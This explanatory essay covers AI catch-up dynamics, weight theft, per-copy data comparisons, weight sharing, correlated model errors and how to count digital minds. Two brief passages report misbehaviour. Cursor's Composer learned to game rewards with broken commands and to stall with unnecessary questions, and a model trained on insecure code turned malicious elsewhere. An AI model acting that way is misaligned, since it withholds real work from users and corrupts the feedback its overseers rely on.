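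Patel underestimates how easily methods spread. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to each other, and just knowing that something works encourages others to try it. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, working from only a rough description of the method. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing its first in 2024. A lot of pretraining text is also on the public web, so followers can collect it without distilling another model.

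Followers' smaller supply of computation can explain much of the lag without any special role for data. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. By Alexander's estimate, effective computation at the frontier grows 10.7-fold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the computation and equally good methods would be about a year behind. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. A threefold saving would cut the lag to six months, and a fivefold saving to three and a half, which are close to the lags researchers observe. The calculation is crude, but it shows that short lags are possible even if computation and algorithms drive most of the progress.

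SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, says the gap moves in cycles. One company leaps ahead with a new method, and the others work out what it did and copy it, with some help from distillation. This would explain why the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its own reasoning model.

Epoch AI finds that distillation helps followers much more than leaders, whereas ideas flow in both directions and large companies can afford more experiments. This supports Patel's emphasis on distillation. The short lag between leaders and followers is therefore good evidence that followers can get useful data cheaply, but weak evidence that data is the main cause of progress.

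### Theft of weights

The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence", by which it means model outputs. Stealing a model's weights would be more serious, because the thief would get everything the model can do, possibly before its release and without its safeguards. The owner couldn't recall the copy and might not know it existed.

The best-known cases are leaks by people who had permission to use the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within two weeks someone had posted it publicly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model.

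Security experts think states pose a much greater risk than these cases suggest. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and similar groups, but not a state determined to target it.

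How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on how soon the same abilities will be available legally. If a public open-weight model will match the stolen one in six months, the thief gains at most a six-month advantage. Stealing an unreleased model gains the thief more if it is far ahead of anything the developer's rivals can build.

### What a copied model doesn't bring with it

A company with a copy of K3 still needs at least 20 H100 chips to hold its weights, and far more to serve many users. Chips are much less evenly spread than model files. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart.

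For years Chinese developers could rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A new US rule made this harder on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

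Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. A company that releases a model every six months, each two months behind the frontier at release, is eight months behind just before the next one comes out. With a year between releases, it falls 14 months behind. The new models would probably also be worse, because the company would have less computation to train them.

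The rule doesn't stop American companies from running Chinese models they have already downloaded, so the country that trains an open-weight model may not be the one that uses it most. Improvements in smaller models also reduce the need for specialised chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

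A model's file doesn't include the knowledge of how to use it well. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the setup around it. A company that downloads a model has to build a suitable setup itself, test it and connect it to its own records. AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to tune its setup to them.

The hardest thing to copy is the ability to train the next model. A weights file doesn't include the training text, the practice environments or the results of failed experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy the leaders' training methods. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many kinds of environment. Leading companies can also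 keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves followers with less to learn from.

This helps explain why followers can stay close without taking the lead. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks.

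### Whether small developers will converge on the frontier

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, argues that developers with little money will eventually come close to the leaders anyway. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief about the paper, gives its main assumptions:

- Two developers start by spending $1,000 each on training. The leader's budget grows 3.6-fold a year, while the small developer's stays the same.
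- Both train on the same kind of data, and the same scaling law applies to both.
- Both benefit equally from better chips, which double in power about every two years, and better algorithms, which double the effective computation about every eight months.

On these assumptions, the small developer's effective computation quadruples each year and the leader's grows 14.4-fold. According to the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, quadrupling computation removes about 22% of the avoidable loss, the part that a larger network and more data could eliminate. The table shows each developer's avoidable loss over 12 years as a percentage of its starting level.

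| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | $47,000 | 47.6% | 24.0% | 23.6 |
| 6 | $2.2 million | 22.7% | 5.8% | 16.9 |
| 9 | $102 million | 10.8% | 1.4% | 9.4 |
| 12 | $4.7 billion | 5.1% | 0.3% | 4.8 |

The difference grows for about three years and then shrinks because the leader has no loss left to remove, even though it goes on to spend millions of times as much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that restricting access to chips won't be enough to control powerful AI in the long run, and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

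A small difference in loss may still matter a lot. In year 12 the small developer has only reached the level the leader passed soon after year 6, so its lag has grown to almost six years. Small improvements in reliability also add up in long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that does so in 0.1% of steps will finish it 90% of the time. Benchmarks can hide these differences because models' scores bunch together as they approach the maximum.

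The assumption of equal data and algorithms is also generous. Distillation and published research make it partly true, but companies have good reasons to keep their best methods and practice environments secret. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that their model may not hold if leading systems learn from synthetic data or from examples they choose themselves, which could give them skills that aren't in the shared data. Competition may be another exception, because even a slight advantage can decide a contest between two hackers or two stock traders.

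The short lags of 2026 are weak evidence for or against the argument, because the companies that have caught up are larger than the small developer it describes. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 times that developer's budget on V3's final training run alone.

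## What copying changes when a person is compared with a model

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets skills that took trillions of tokens to produce, so it is unclear how much training data to attribute to each copy. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. If a million instances of it were running, each instance's share would be 15 million tokens, or about 11 million words. An average child in the Denver recordings hears that many words in about two and a half years.

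### One learner, one copy or one hour of work

The result depends on whether one divides the corpus by the number of instances or the number of users. With 58,000 instances, each one's share would be 260 million tokens, as many as a young adult has received at the hourly rate Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A billion users would get about 11,000 words each, fewer than the Denver children heard in a day.

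| Unit | Person | Model trained on 15 trillion tokens | Model compared with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 260 million tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 58,000 times more |
| One of a million instances | 260 million tokens | 15 million tokens | 17 times less |
| One hour of work | 3,250 tokens | 1,700 tokens | about half |

The last row assumes a human career of 80,000 hours and a million instances that each work nonstop for a year, doing one job at a time.

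The low figures measure how little training data a developer needs per instance to supply a skill. They don't measure how well the model learns, because every instance has the knowledge from all 15 trillion tokens. If the developer shut down all but one of the instances, the last one would have exactly the same knowledge as before, although its share of the data would be a million times larger. Similarly, when a teacher explains fractions once to 30 children, each child hears the whole lesson.

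We can also add up the people's data instead of dividing the model's. A million young adults have received 260 trillion tokens between them, 17 times as much as the model. But they know different things, while a million instances of the model all have the same training. One person can repair a particular kind of lift, for example, and another knows which of her village's wells run dry in August.

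On a task that the model has never learned, a million instances are no better than one. More instances would help only if each learned something different and they could combine what they had learned.

### Pooling what the copies learn

The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton considers this kind of pooling a major advantage of digital networks over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he describes learning that exploits the quirks of one piece of hardware as "mortal", because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. A younger system can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, and he calls education "a slow and painful process".

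Digital copies can share what they learn more directly:

1. Each copy starts with the same weights and receives different data.
2. Each works out how it would change its weights to fit that data.
3. The copies exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 in two identical copies of a model. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.02, so both copies apply the average change and set it to 0.51. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from data that only the other received.

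In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can carry that in under two minutes. At 4 bits per token, sending that many bits through language would take 250 billion tokens, about as much as a thousand people together hear and read by adulthood. But each bit of a weight change is probably much less useful than each bit of good teaching. A teacher can pass on just the conclusion, such as "boil the water first", which takes two seconds to say even though people may have learned it only after many deaths.

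Developers already combine weight changes in this way during every large training run, which makes training faster but does not reduce the total amount of data needed. If a learner needs a million attempts to master a task, a thousand copies still need about a thousand attempts each. If a million cars had shared Tesla's 10 billion miles of supervised self-driving equally, each would have driven 10,000 miles, about what many people drive in a year, but the software would have learned no more from each mile.

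Averaging also requires copies of the same network. If the copies train separately for too long, the same weight may serve different functions in different copies, and averaging can then make them all worse. Averaging the weights of two models with different designs isn't useful, so one model has to learn from the other's outputs, as in distillation. This is much closer to how people teach each other.

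People can also pool knowledge through teaching and writing, even though their brains differ. A student can learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it. Most of what an educated person knows came from others. Language models also depend on knowledge that people passed down, but a new copy of a trained model has it without any further training.

### Models that learn from their users

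A few deployed models now share lessons from use through a central training system. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, described how it retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Software records what users do with the model's work and turns it into rewards. The training system then adjusts the weights, and Cursor releases a new version about every five hours. Cursor trains on real use because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer.

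The weights stay fixed between versions, but a programmer in Lisbon who rejects an edit can affect what the model does for a programmer in Seoul the same day. No human profession can spread a lesson to all its members that quickly.

The published gains are small for the amount of data involved. daily.dev reports that Cursor collects billions of tokens from its users. In a test with Composer 1.5, the method led users to keep the model's edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. One billion tokens is about four times as much language as a young adult has received. But Composer was already well trained, so it had less room to improve than a beginner would. Daily Dose of DS expects the gains to compound as new versions come out, but we can't tell from one comparison how long that would last.

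Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, a model that suggests changes while a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect data for the next. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

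Sharing weights spreads bad habits as quickly as good ones. Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. This kind of training is also better at teaching a model what programmers generally want than at teaching it one firm's own rules, because few sessions would reward the model for following those rules.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand judges

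Instances with the same weights have the same gaps in their knowledge. Models from different companies also share many of their mistakes, so asking several of them reduces the problem less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

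| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

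Some of this agreement may be harmless. If an answer key contains mistakes, good models will give the same correct answers and be marked wrong. People also tend to choose the most tempting wrong answer, and the study did not measure how often people agree with each other. Another 2025 study, by Wenger and Kenett, did include people. It found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, according to Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work on code written by a single model, which varied less than the code it had trained on. Changing the prompt or increasing the randomness of the model's output did not solve the problem.

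Voting among copies therefore achieves less than it seems to. Suppose a model answers 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly:

- On 60% of the questions, every copy is right.
- On 20%, every copy is wrong because of something missing or mistaken in the training.
- On the remaining 20%, each copy has an independent 75% chance of being right.

The table compares a majority vote among these copies with one among independent judges who are also right 75% of the time.

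| Voters | Independent judges are right | Copies are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 97% | 79% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

Voting among 11 copies is enough to remove most of the random mistakes, but no number of copies can fix the shared ones. Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of copies and *r* is the correlation between any two copies' mistakes. Here *r* is 0.8, so a thousand copies are equivalent to about 1.25 independent judges. If *r* were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about ten.

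Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, only 0.3% would have got none. Some overlap is desirable, since some applicants are unsuitable for the job. But when the models make the same error about someone's CV, applying to more firms helps that person little.

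Copies are much more useful when someone can check the results. If 10,000 agents search for a proof, one success is enough, and proof-checking software can reject the failures. A developer can also vary the agents' attempts by giving them different documents or methods. But the agents still share gaps, so an idea that none of them is likely to have may remain unlikely however many search.

### How many minds many copies make

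Copies with the same knowledge may not count as separate minds either, if they have minds at all. If a provider runs one model on 100 server racks, each with its own instance handling 300 long programming sessions, there are several ways to count any minds involved.

| What counts as one mind | How many there are |
|---|---|
| The model, as defined by its design and weights | 1 |
| An instance on particular hardware | 100 |
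| The model's activity in one conversation | 30,000 |
| The calculation of one output token | about 1 million every second |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the arguments over these choices. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. He adds that it does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently across contexts to have a single coherent set of beliefs and desires. He also rejects the hardware, because a provider may process one part of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine serves many other people.

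The remaining possibility is the conversation. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". An online shopping basket is similar, since it is real and keeps its contents even though several computers may handle it. Chalmers also compares these entities with the characters in the television series *Severance*, whose memories of work are cut off from the rest of their lives. He says the entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they have genuine minds.

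Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of the calculation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting partner. He argues that if anything here is conscious, it is either a single step or the physical system that runs the model.

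Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also passes on the results of its earlier processing, which it stores in its KV cache. To predict the 101st token, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is clearly more than the words alone. But a provider can delete the cache and recalculate it from the transcript and weights, so Birch could answer that the cache adds nothing new. Beckmann and Butlin could still argue that what matters is how later steps use it.

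They also disagree with Chalmers about conversations in which the provider switches models. Chalmers counts one continuing individual, while they favour counting one per model. They take seriously the possibility that minds belong to personas, the characters a model adopts. In some experiments, training a model to write insecure code made it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. If such a character persists across a model's conversations, thousands of them might involve the same mind.

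The choice also affects the comparison of sample efficiency. If the mind is the model, the 15 trillion training tokens are its own experience, and it learned very slowly. If the mind exists only for one conversation, it never read those tokens. It started with what the model had learned from them, much as a baby starts with what evolution produced, and its prompt is the only data it has received. By that count it learns new things very quickly but forgets them all when the conversation ends. The developer needs the same amount of training text either way.

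Some critics doubt that the question is worth asking in this form. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that phrases such as "an AI" and "several AIs" assume that a subject exists before anyone has shown that it does. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) finds the search for the model's physical location interesting but a dead end, and argues that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

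### Identical experiences, welfare and votes

An older paper, Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006), argues that two conscious brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so added pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Bostrom finds it absurd that nobody could then cause any new suffering in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably exists already.

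Arnold Zuboff argues for the opposite view. He imagines two identical brains side by side, and a surgeon who swaps their parts one at a time. If you are the brain on the left, you never seem to move to the right, yet all your original parts end up there. Zuboff concludes that you must have been in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain you call yours.

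Bostrom asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious program and splitting each of its wires lengthwise. He says one mind becomes two when insulation separates the halves, because each half could then respond to different inputs without affecting the other. He also argues that unreliable parts could produce a fractional number of experiences.

By Bostrom's test, users whose requests share a chip would seem to be talking to separate minds, since changing one person's prompt should not affect another person's answer. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, is less sure. He argues that it is coherent to hold either that interwoven calculations support many minds or that they support at most one. The dispute between Bostrom and Zuboff matters less for ordinary chatbots, because different conversations put a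 model in different states. Even someone who thinks identical states share one experience could count those as two experiences.

Forecasts of the number of digital minds depend heavily on how they are counted. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. He defines digital minds by visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and an ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. He counts each role a model plays for users separately, so one model that provides a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred minds. Counting each set of weights once would give a far smaller number.

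Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the number of copies matters because conscious copies could have claims to votes and resources. If digital minds could multiply quickly, the money for an equal basic income might run out. They acknowledge that an exact copy might be another instance of the same person. They also note that if people could duplicate themselves, societies would probably change their voting rules, perhaps by making a person share one vote with all their copies.

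*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper confuses two claims. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a "super-beneficiary" as an individual that gets more well-being from resources than any human can, but the first reason it gives for expecting such beings is that digital minds could be numerous. A large group can outweigh one person even if no member has an unusually strong claim. The criticism of the definition is fair, but the difficulty with voting comes from numbers alone. Shared votes would prevent people from winning elections by making copies, whether the 30,000 programming sessions involve one mind or 30,000, but they would not help anyone decide how much suffering there is if those sessions are painful.
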